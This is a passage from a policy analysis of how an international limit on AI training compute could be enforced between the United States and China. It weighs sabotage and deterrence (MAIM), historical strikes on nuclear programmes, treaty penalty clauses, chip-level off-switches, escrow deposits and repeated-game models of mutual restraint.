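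The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM differs in that the attack comes before the danger rather than in reply to it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

### Would a rival's project threaten survival?

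In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubted that one country would get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the rest. They estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted one. They also expected a country's nuclear weapons to survive even if a rival developed superintelligence.

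James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. If its missiles became vulnerable, it could look for other ways to deliver a warhead, and Fearon thinks there are many. A government that accepted this argument would dislike a rival's lead in AI but would have little reason to risk a war over it.

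Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once a developer fully automated AI research, so that AI systems designed their own successors. They call this an intelligence recursion. Most leading AI companies are planning for one, and Hendrycks and Khoja think no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. They answer the complaint that hardly anyone yet regards AI training as an act of war by arguing that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

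MAIM depends less on whether a sudden leap in AI is possible than on whether the American and Chinese governments believe it is, and so far neither seems to expect one. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes American officials as confident of staying ahead and Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. It argues that this complacency makes a preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

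The premise would be easier to accept under a compute limit. Two governments that had agreed to give up training runs their companies already carry out would presumably have done so because they feared superintelligence, and a secret run by either would look far more threatening than the same run does today.

Nuclear weapons make attacking a rival's data centres less attractive in two ways. If Fearon is right, a country's own weapons protect it from the rival's superintelligence, and the rival's weapons deter the attack. Goldstein and Salib argue that if advanced AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, states would take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, whoever was winning the race. Threats of force are therefore most believable if AI undermines deterrence, which is also the most dangerous case.

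### Seeing the project

Sabotage requires knowing what to sabotage and when. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, arguing that disruption would clearly be justified if thousands of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own.

David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* that this line comes too late, because a recursion might move too fast for other states to identify it and respond. It also has no clear starting point. The share of research that AI does grows smoothly, so a developer could approach full automation without obviously crossing the line. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents are already important enough to AI engineering that an early form of the process may be underway.

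Even developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and further training or better tools can make a finished model more capable. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from outside. Jason Ross Arnold similarly warned in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a sudden jump in capability could take a rival by surprise. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues thought the uncertainty would lead each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

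Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that vague red lines can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its planes shot down near NATO territory, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

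Both examples concern acts that everyone already regards as hostile. Training an AI model is ordinary business, and a company could cross a vague line without its government knowing it existed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, mild sabotage can show where the line is. That could work once or twice, but each attempt would also give the target a reason to hide its work.

A compute limit would fix much of this by supplying the red line. Training above 10^24 FLOP, or running a large cluster without inspectors, is far easier to define than dangerous AI research. Abecassis recommends drawing the line earlier in this way, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. In the Perry World House volume, the policy researcher Miles Brundage distinguishes threatening force over a breach of defined standards from a pre-emptive strike, which states consider partly because no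 such standards exist. He wants a range of responses with a stated trigger for each.

An agreement would also remove a circularity that Abecassis found in MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of attack to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to attack. If states agreed to inspections first, a sudden end to them would be a warning.

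### Disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is unusually exposed to attack. A leading project needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to move easily underground. Most laboratories have weak security. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and divert money from research, so a state that tried would fall behind.

Abecassis agrees that a state could do damage but doubts that it could do enough. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so if an attack corrupted a run, they would lose only the work since the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis also took part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both teams but did not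 stop them.

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. One attack might end one forbidden run, but the violator could then start again somewhere else. The table shows how much of a country's chip stock an attacker would have to destroy to prevent that. It uses the rough stocks given earlier, about 11 million H100-equivalents in the United States and two million in China, and assumes that the violator can put a tenth of the surviving chips into one run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

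| Share of chips destroyed | Time for the United States to reach 10^27 FLOP | Time for China to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 days | 145 days |
| 50% | 53 days | 290 days |
| 90% | 260 days | 4 years |
| 99% | 7 years | 40 years |

Destroying half of a country's chips only doubles the time it needs to do the same computation. Destroying nine-tenths would delay China by several years but the United States by less than one. A campaign on that scale would not be a limited strike. As with sanctions and chips, the United States is harder to hold to a limit than China.

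Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It can slow the project, force its owner to spend money on protection, and push developers towards less alarming methods. If the owner kept going regardless, other states would at least know its intentions. This argument is reasonable if the goal is to buy time for negotiation, but weaker if a single completed run could decide the contest.

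A government that feared sabotage could also make its data centres harder to attack, and newer RAND work recommends something close to this. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody would think an attack worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more resilient AI industry that could survive a crisis, and rejects restrictions on the pace of progress. Such measures would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would also make a compute limit much harder to verify, since inspectors need large, known and concentrated sites.

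### Would anyone hold back?

In the original RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that even if a government could detect and disable a forbidden project, threatening to do so might fail, because giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Iklé objected to merely restoring the balance for the same reason. Abecassis concludes that a strong enough threat would have to include attacks on targets beyond the project. Those attacks are also the most likely to start a war.

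A great power threatened with sabotage for violating compute limits can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to decide whether an America with superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war now. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres, although they call the strategy risky.

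In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from December 2025, the argument becomes a set of probabilities, with the United States in the lead:

- about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence
- about 60 per cent that China would then attack, and delay American AI by at least six months
- about 60 per cent that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

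Together these give about a one-in-four chance that MAIM would work as described, and a rough idea of how much it could contribute to enforcing a compute limit. If the first two give the chance that China responds (r = 0.42) and the last is taken as the chance that the response ends the project (q = 0.6), the penalty would have to be about 1.8 times the gain to deter the United States, even if detection were certain. The probabilities are one analyst's guesses, and the essay itself warns that the premises affect each other. For example, Washington might never start the project if it thought a Chinese attack likely.

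Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this criticism concerns the race for superintelligence and not their proposal. They argue that states would be tempted to attack threatening projects anyway, and that a known escalation ladder with talks and inspections is safer than improvised attacks. They are probably right that the ladder is safer, but the threat might not be strong enough to hold a great power to a limit.

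### Strikes on states without nuclear weapons

The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. The Security Council condemned the raid but imposed no sanctions. Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium, and outsiders learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Defeat and inspections ended the programme.

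On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria's eastern desert, which American officials believed North Korea had helped to build. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Israel's silence let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating without admitting a humiliation. Syria, which had only one reactor, relied on foreign suppliers and had little money, is not known to have tried again. A similar strike would probably do less to stop China or the United States, which have many data centres and the engineers to build more.

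Iran was the largest of the three targets. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and killing its commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck three sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire began two days after the American strikes. The Pentagon estimated that the American strikes had set the nuclear programme back by up to two years. But Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign.

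An attack on a data centre would probably disrupt inspections, as the attack on Iran did. A state would be unlikely to keep admitting inspectors from a treaty partner that had just bombed its facilities, and inspectors would lose track of any chips or weights that survived, as they did of Iran's uranium.

In all three cases, countries that had nuclear weapons, or in Israel's case almost certainly had them, attacked countries that did not. This fits a finding in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study of when states might go to war over the technology. The study estimates that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack is more likely to come from a state preserving a monopoly on advanced AI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. MAIM mostly relies on the second kind, in which the country that is behind attacks the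 leader.

### China's bomb, 1963 to 1969

The United States once considered attacking the nuclear programme of a very large country, China. President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify an attack, which might miss some facilities and would at best delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October.

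American officials decided not to attack China even though it could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons at that time. Their intelligence was incomplete, the gain would have been temporary, and they did not think the threat was grave enough. Almost the same reasons apply to attacking a large training run, but a government that expected a superintelligence to kill everyone would weigh the threat very differently.

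The Soviet Union went further in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The United States made its opposition known. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few weapons that could reach Soviet cities. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and they reopened border talks that month.

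Soviet pressure therefore worked on the border dispute, where China could talk without conceding much, but it did not stop the nuclear programme. China tested another hydrogen bomb in late September, during the crisis. The case suggests that even a frightened government will keep a technology it considers essential to its survival, and that fear may make it less willing to give the technology up.

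Nuclear-armed countries sometimes attack each other's territory. In May 2025 India fired missiles into Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and over four days the two countries struck each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire. So a limited strike on a nuclear power need not end in nuclear war. But India was punishing an attack that had already killed its citizens, and it did not try to destroy an industry Pakistan thought vital.

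### The threat that leaves something to chance

A nuclear threat may have some force even if a deliberate nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe. Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government cannot convincingly threaten to commit suicide, but it can take a step that raises the risk of a war nobody chooses. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and compared it to two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff, one of whom starts to dance. The opponent then has to decide whether to keep sharing the risk.

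The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of a threat of force against a great power. In October 1962 Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it was installing in Cuba, and ordered a naval blockade of the island. With American warships and Soviet submarines manoeuvring close together, either side could have started a war by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles less than two weeks after Kennedy learned of them. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

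Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, to avoid a decisive disadvantage, especially if the other side's AI systems were clearly improving themselves. But Cuba was an easier case in several respects. The missiles were on an island close to Florida, where American forces were much stronger, and American aircraft could photograph their removal. Kennedy also never demanded that the Soviet Union give up missiles on its own soil.

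In the deterrence condition, the risk of war raises the violator's expected penalty by e·W, where e is the chance that a response leads to war and W is the cost of that war to each side. In the earlier example, the gain is 100, the ordinary penalty is 60, and others detect nine violations in ten. A 5 per cent chance of a war that would cost each side 2,000 adds 100 to the expected penalty.

| Chance that the response stops the project (q) | Chance of a response needed to deter, without the risk of war | With the risk of war | Harm the responder must be avoiding for the response to be worth it |
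|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No value is enough | About 0.62 | More than 500 |
| 0.8 | About 0.8 | About 0.46 | More than 125 |

The middle columns show that, with the risk of war, even an attack that would probably fail can deter the violator if it thinks the attack is likely enough. The last column shows the difficulty, which is that the responder would face the same war and so gains from acting only if the harm it avoids, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds 100. An attack with a 20 per cent chance of success makes sense only for a state that would lose more than five times as much from the violation as the violator gains. The violator can make the same calculation and will discount a threat that its rival would be foolish to carry out.

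A risky threat therefore adds most when the response would probably work anyway. This favours measures that raise the chance of success (q) in advance, such as concentrating chips in a few known places, over more frightening language. It also explains why the lower steps on the escalation ladder are useful. Covert sabotage of a training run carries a small risk of war, so a government might actually do it, and a rival might expect it to.

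Both sides must understand the risk, however. In 1962 each government knew what a nuclear missile could do. Rendall and colleagues warn that military AI could shorten the time for decisions, and that clandestine cyberattacks could leave a government unaware that its own forces were compromised. Two governments might then enter a crisis each believing it had the upper hand, and more would be left to chance than either intended.

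### Stopping a run that has started

Threats of force are better suited to deterring a violation than to compelling a state to stop one. A government can decide not to start a forbidden run without anyone knowing that a threat influenced it. To stop a run already underway, it must give in to an open demand after spending the money, perhaps weeks before the model is finished. The closer the run is to completion, the less work remains and the more the violator would lose by stopping.

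Climbing the ladder step by step also takes more time than a fast run allows. If a government took four steps and spent a month on each to see whether it had worked, a run on 100,000 H100s aimed at 10^27 FLOP would be about two-fifths complete after those four months, and a run on a million would have finished during the first. Against a large cluster, the responding state would have to start near the top of the ladder, where it would be least willing to act and least likely to believe that its evidence was good enough.

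After the run ends there may be nothing left to threaten. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to build human-level AI, makes the contrast with a nuclear standoff explicit. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. Striking first pays only if the prize is larger than

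(I + (1 − π)·D) / π

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 1,020, and one with a one-in-ten chance needs more than 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make waiting safe, because only an enormous prize would justify an attack. In the model's AI race, the country that finishes first dominates the other completely, so the loser cannot punish it and waiting is dangerous. This result depends on the assumption of complete domination. If Fearon is right, the loser would still have its nuclear weapons and could refuse the winner's demands.

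Both possibilities favour acting early. Force would be most useful against an unmonitored data centre while its owner was still building it. Pressure over the Krasnoyarsk radar also worked during construction. An attack at that stage would kill fewer people, and a rival would have months to try protest first. Even an early attack would strike the soil of a nuclear power, and leaders would have to decide at the time whether the agreement was worth that risk.

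## Penalties written into an agreement in advance

A government that discovers a forbidden training run has to work out what it has found, persuade its allies, choose a response and accept the consequences, all while the run continues. Two governments could save some of this time by writing the response into their agreement. This would also make the response more credible, because a government that had promised in a treaty to cut off chips within a week would look weak if it didn't, and the violator would find it hard to call the cutoff an unprovoked attack. In the deterrence condition, an agreed response raises r, the chance that a response follows. It also raises q, since an earlier response is more likely to stop the run.

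Most plans for compute limits do not specify penalties in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the response to a serious violation as an open challenge, with options ranging from reciprocal non-compliance to cyberattacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of inspection methods, excludes enforcement from its scope. The MIRI draft is the most detailed exception.

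### The steps in the MIRI draft

Article XI of the draft covers disputes. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that the host must allow within 24 hours of the council calling for it. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives ten days for a reply, and shortened the deadline because AI develops quickly.

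These deadlines add up to about six days, not counting the council's deliberations. In that time, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a million would perform about a fifth of 10^27. Britain and the United States took about 200 days after Pasechnik's defection to deliver their first formal protest, so the deadlines could save a lot of time.

If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chip clusters and destroying AI hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, states should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping.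 The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression.

Under Article XII, any party may act on "credible evidence" without the council's permission, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The accuser does not have to prove intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes the rule clear, but a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly over the ceiling, would fall under the same article as one a thousand times larger. Only the requirement that actions be "necessary and proportionate" distinguishes the two cases, and each government would interpret that for itself.

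### When a council member is the violator

The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. If American intelligence found a forbidden run in China, Beijing could lawfully refuse the challenge inspection, vote against a finding of violation and block the call for sanctions, so every response in Article XI would fail. The United States could still act alone under Article XII, and it could then veto any finding that it had gone too far.

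Washington would therefore still have to decide whether to risk a conflict with a nuclear power, much as it would without a treaty. The treaty would give it some advantages, including inspection records, an agreed definition of a violation and China's promise not to retaliate. But a government that had broken the treaty's main promise might well retaliate anyway.

Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, which they leave to nonproliferation and enforcement. The nonproliferation measures, such as export controls, focus mainly on states outside the agreement. They cite Iraq, Iran and North Korea as precedents for enforcement.

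*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same text on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, instead gives council seats to the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. This council decides most questions by majority vote, so eight votes could approve an inspection in China or the United States over its objection. That would make both countries less willing to sign, and either could ignore the council's finding, as the United States ignored the International Court of Justice's ruling for Nicaragua. Still, a majority finding could persuade governments that would distrust an accusation from Washington or Beijing alone, and their support would matter for sanctions.

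A third possibility is to keep the veto but require a vote to stop penalties rather than to impose them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not block them, but called the move invalid and refused to recognise it.

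In a compute agreement, penalties could likewise begin a fixed number of days after an accusation unless both countries agreed to stop them. The violator could no longer block the response by voting against it. But either government could punish the other on weak evidence, and in Lippitz and Strait's model, a state that expects false accusations gains little from being honest. The accuser would still have to carry out the penalties and bear their cost.

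*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" modelled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency refers serious cases to the Security Council. The proposal adds measures such as revoked licences and chips that deactivate themselves. The NPT is a poor guide to handling the United States or China, because it accepts both as nuclear-weapon states and requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. It has had limited success even against a much weaker state, North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme through repeated rounds of sanctions.

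The more useful part of the proposal is its distinction between proactive and reactive enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare proactive enforcement to withholding tax from wages, and reactive enforcement to collecting unpaid tax later. Withholding is easier because the tax office never has to take money from someone who already has it. A compute agreement could similarly block a forbidden run before it starts, so nobody has to decide whether to punish a great power afterwards.

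### Twelve months to dismantle

A state can leave the MIRI agreement by citing its "supreme interests", as in most arms control treaties, but Article XV requires 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must either place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines under council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state would still be subject to Protective Actions.

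The penalty would be severe if a departing state complied. At 2025 prices, the American stock of chips would be worth about $340 billion and China's about $60 billion. But a government that left in order to train a larger model would need those chips and would probably refuse to give them up. With 100,000 of them, it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days, before the notice period ended. The requirement would be more useful as an early warning, since a state that announced its departure but did not begin dismantling its chips would reveal its plans.

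*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) favors a four-month notice period for withdrawal, mainly so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that is catching up. The period is four months because developers have built a frontier data centre that quickly. It is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements compared in an earlier study. Finke adds that members are more likely to cheat on a treaty that is too hard to leave. This is a reasonable concern, but in an agreement between the United States and China the greater danger is the departing member, and four months would give the other little time to respond.

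Finke assumes that the parties have no technical means of halting each other's AI development. Only "minor material factors" and concern for their reputation would then hold the great powers to the limit. Several researchers have proposed ways to change that.

### Chips that need permission to run

An AI chip could be designed to work only with a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner gets another licence. If each renewal needed a rival's approval, the rival could stop a violation by doing nothing. The usual reluctance to punish a great power would then help enforcement.

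Short licences would also limit what a violator could gain. With weekly licences, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before its licence expired, and a million H100s could perform ten times as much. The MIRI draft has a manual version of this idea, in which training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing.

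*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as a last resort, the operator of a monitored data centre could cut its power from a single point. They consider only technical feasibility and set aside objections about sovereignty. The operator of a Chinese data centre would answer to the Chinese government, so the plan would fail if China decided to cheat.

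A switch inside the chip would not depend on the operator. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would do an essential part of the chip's work and stop unless it had recently been authorised. Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of the H100. Petrie mainly considers a well-funded private group trying to unlock chips in secret, and treats a state doing so openly as the harder case.

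Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time. The greater threat is a state that tampers with the design or the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore thinks the goal should be to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find. Such evidence would help other governments prove a violation but would not stop one.

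None of these systems is ready. The H100 can already check that its firmware is genuine, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later. But Ansari finds that hardware off-switches still need research and that nobody has built a prototype that requires approval from several parties. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If serious work began now, the chips would be widespread by the early to mid-2030s.

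A great power could also avoid the locks by using older chips. If AI chip sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, chips sold before the locks arrived would make up less than 3 per cent of the world's computing power after four years. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system, not their share. If the United States lost 10 per cent of its present stock each year for four years, a tenth of what remained could still perform 10^27 FLOP in about 40 days. The parties would have to destroy their old chips or keep them under guard, which would be much harder to agree on than a new chip design.

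China could make chips without locks. Huawei may already produce enough chips in a year for one very large training run, and Beijing discourages its companies from buying American chips, even those without an off-switch. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could build its own security processor, with the chip working only when both processors agreed. That would reduce the fear of hidden back doors. They concede that a state with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement gradually by making chips without locks, although the others would have some time to react.

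### Who controls the switch

If either country's approval were enough to renew a licence, a violator could approve its own chips. Requiring both to approve would let each shut down the other's AI industry whenever it liked. With only two states there is no arrangement in between, so a workable system would need other parties to hold approval keys too.

| Approval needed | Could a violator approve its own chips? | Could one rival shut them down alone? |
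|---|---|---|
| Either of two states | Yes | No |
| Both of two states | No | Yes |
| Any two of three states | No | No, both of the others must refuse |
| Any three of five states | No | No, three of the other four must refuse |

Aarne and Petrie mention the first arrangement as a safeguard against abuse. It would protect the United States or China well, but it would make the switch useless against either. The last two arrangements look better if the extra states are independent. The United States and China would presumably each object to a friend or ally of the other holding the deciding key. A neutral country holding it would come under great pressure from both during a crisis.

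The power to shut down AI chips could be abused. As well as training models, the chips run the models that banks, hospitals and armies use every day, so a general shutdown would be an attack on a country's economy. A government could also threaten a shutdown over an unrelated dispute, such as Taiwan. China's rare earth licences in 2025 showed how easily a permit system can be used to pressure other countries. A government that expected a shutdown might start removing the locks on its chips early, and its rival might take that as the start of a violation.

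Engineers could limit what the switch blocks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might always let small clusters run, along with certain approved uses, such as running existing models that the parties consider safe. Withholding a licence would then mainly block new training, without disrupting hospitals. This would make the switch much less useful as a weapon, and a great power would be more likely to accept it. However, the chips would have to distinguish reliably between training and ordinary use, and a violator would have a strong incentive to disguise training as ordinary use.

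Locks might even make an agreement less stable. If inspectors only reported violations, a state that caught its rival cheating could resume large training runs immediately. With locks, it would first have to unlock its own chips, while a rival that had secretly bypassed the locks would already be training. The rival could also refuse to approve everyone else's licences. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, unless a breach lasting only hours could decide the contest, which they doubt.

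Ansari considers remote shutdown politically "speculative" whatever its technical merits, and points out that not even the IAEA can disable a member's nuclear facilities from afar. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how to control an international off-switch and how to protect it from hackers or a misaligned AI. Governments would need good answers to both before they gave anyone a switch that could stop most of the world's AI.

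### Clusters on foreign soil

Governments could give up control of their chips without altering them, by keeping them in another country. Scher and colleagues mention this option but leave it out of their main text. If a state broke the agreement or left it, the host could cut the power or seize the hardware on its own soil, so nobody would have to bomb the violator's territory.

The idea has a precedent in the Iran deal. In December 2015 Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, which lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb. The arrangement limited Iran's existing stock but could not stop it from producing more, and from 2019, after the United States had left the deal, Iran built up a new stock. A country with chip factories could likewise build up a new stock of chips.

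A great power would also have to send away nearly all its chips. Moving half of them abroad, like destroying half in an attack, would only double the time the rest needed for a large training run. No state has placed clusters abroad for this purpose, and neither government is likely to put military computing in a foreign country. The owner could also threaten the host, or copy the model weights home before the host acted. Chinese companies already rent computing power in Malaysia, but only because American chips are easier to use there, and they could leave at any time.

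### Deposits and benefits that lapse

Each government could also place money in escrow with a neutral holder and lose it if it violated the agreement. In the earlier example, a response with a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project could not deter a violation worth 100, even when combined with a guaranteed penalty of 60. Adding a deposit of 32, always forfeited on detection, would be just enough to deter it. But nobody can say what the real gain from a violation is worth in money. Russia kept fighting even after Western governments froze nearly half of its reserves.

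The 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran is a modest precedent for a state putting up a deposit. It set aside $1 billion of Iran's money in an account at a Dutch bank, from which a tribunal could award payments to American claimants. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but eventually let it stay below that level. Once a deposit runs out, someone has to compel the state to replace it, which is the same enforcement problem the deposit was meant to solve.

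No escrow account exists for an AI agreement, and a great power could refuse to pay into one. China already holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, part of which other governments could freeze, but the United States would have to make a large deposit for this purpose. Both would also have to trust the holder to release the money when the evidence justified it. Belgium was reluctant to let the EU use Russia's frozen reserves, so Washington and Beijing might reasonably expect a small country holding their money to hesitate too.

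Benefits that need regular renewal would be easier to stop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that states would join a chip agreement partly to keep their access to advanced chips. A supplier could sell chips in monthly instalments and deliver each one only after a clean inspection, so that a violation would end deliveries without a new vote. This could work well with a country that cannot make its own chips, but it would work less well with China, for the reasons that weaken any cutoff. Critics may also see such an agreement as an unfair divide between states that are allowed the technology and states that are not, as the paper acknowledges.

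A benefit withheld from the United States would have to be something other than chips. China already limits some rare earth licences to six months, so it could tie them to compliance and let them expire after a violation. American manufacturers felt a rare earth shortage within weeks in 2025, though a training run on a million chips would take only 29 days. The United States would also have a strong reason to develop other sources as soon as it signed, so China would have to keep its exports attractive enough that the United States never fully replaced them.

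## Mutual restraint without a punisher

Sanctions, chip cutoffs, attacks and automatic penalties all require a government to hurt the violator, usually with some harm to itself. A simpler response is for the other side to resume large training runs. An agreement that holds on this basis is self-enforcing, meaning each party complies because it would lose more from the other's response than it would gain from a violation.

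Iklé expected the threat of ending an agreement to do little to deter cheating, since a cheater would end up no worse off than if nobody had signed. But a government deciding whether to cheat already has the agreement, so losing it is a penalty if the government values it. The size of that penalty depends on how much the government cares about future years and how long it could race alone before its rival noticed.

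### The repeated game

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, including informal understandings and reciprocated self-restraint. Game theorists usually model such cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two states either keeps the limit or races. A state gets T if it alone races, R if both keep the limit, P if both race, and S if it alone keeps the limit, with T > R > P > S. If the states choose only once, racing gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

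Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that repeated play can sustain cooperation between selfish players, as long as they expect to keep meeting and care enough about later rounds. He invited researchers to submit computer programs to two tournaments, in which the programs played the game against each other many times. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both.

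Suppose that a state values each period at δ times the one before, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If it keeps the limit, it gets R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats and the other side takes k periods to respond, it gets T for k periods and P for ever after, worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + P·δ^k] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

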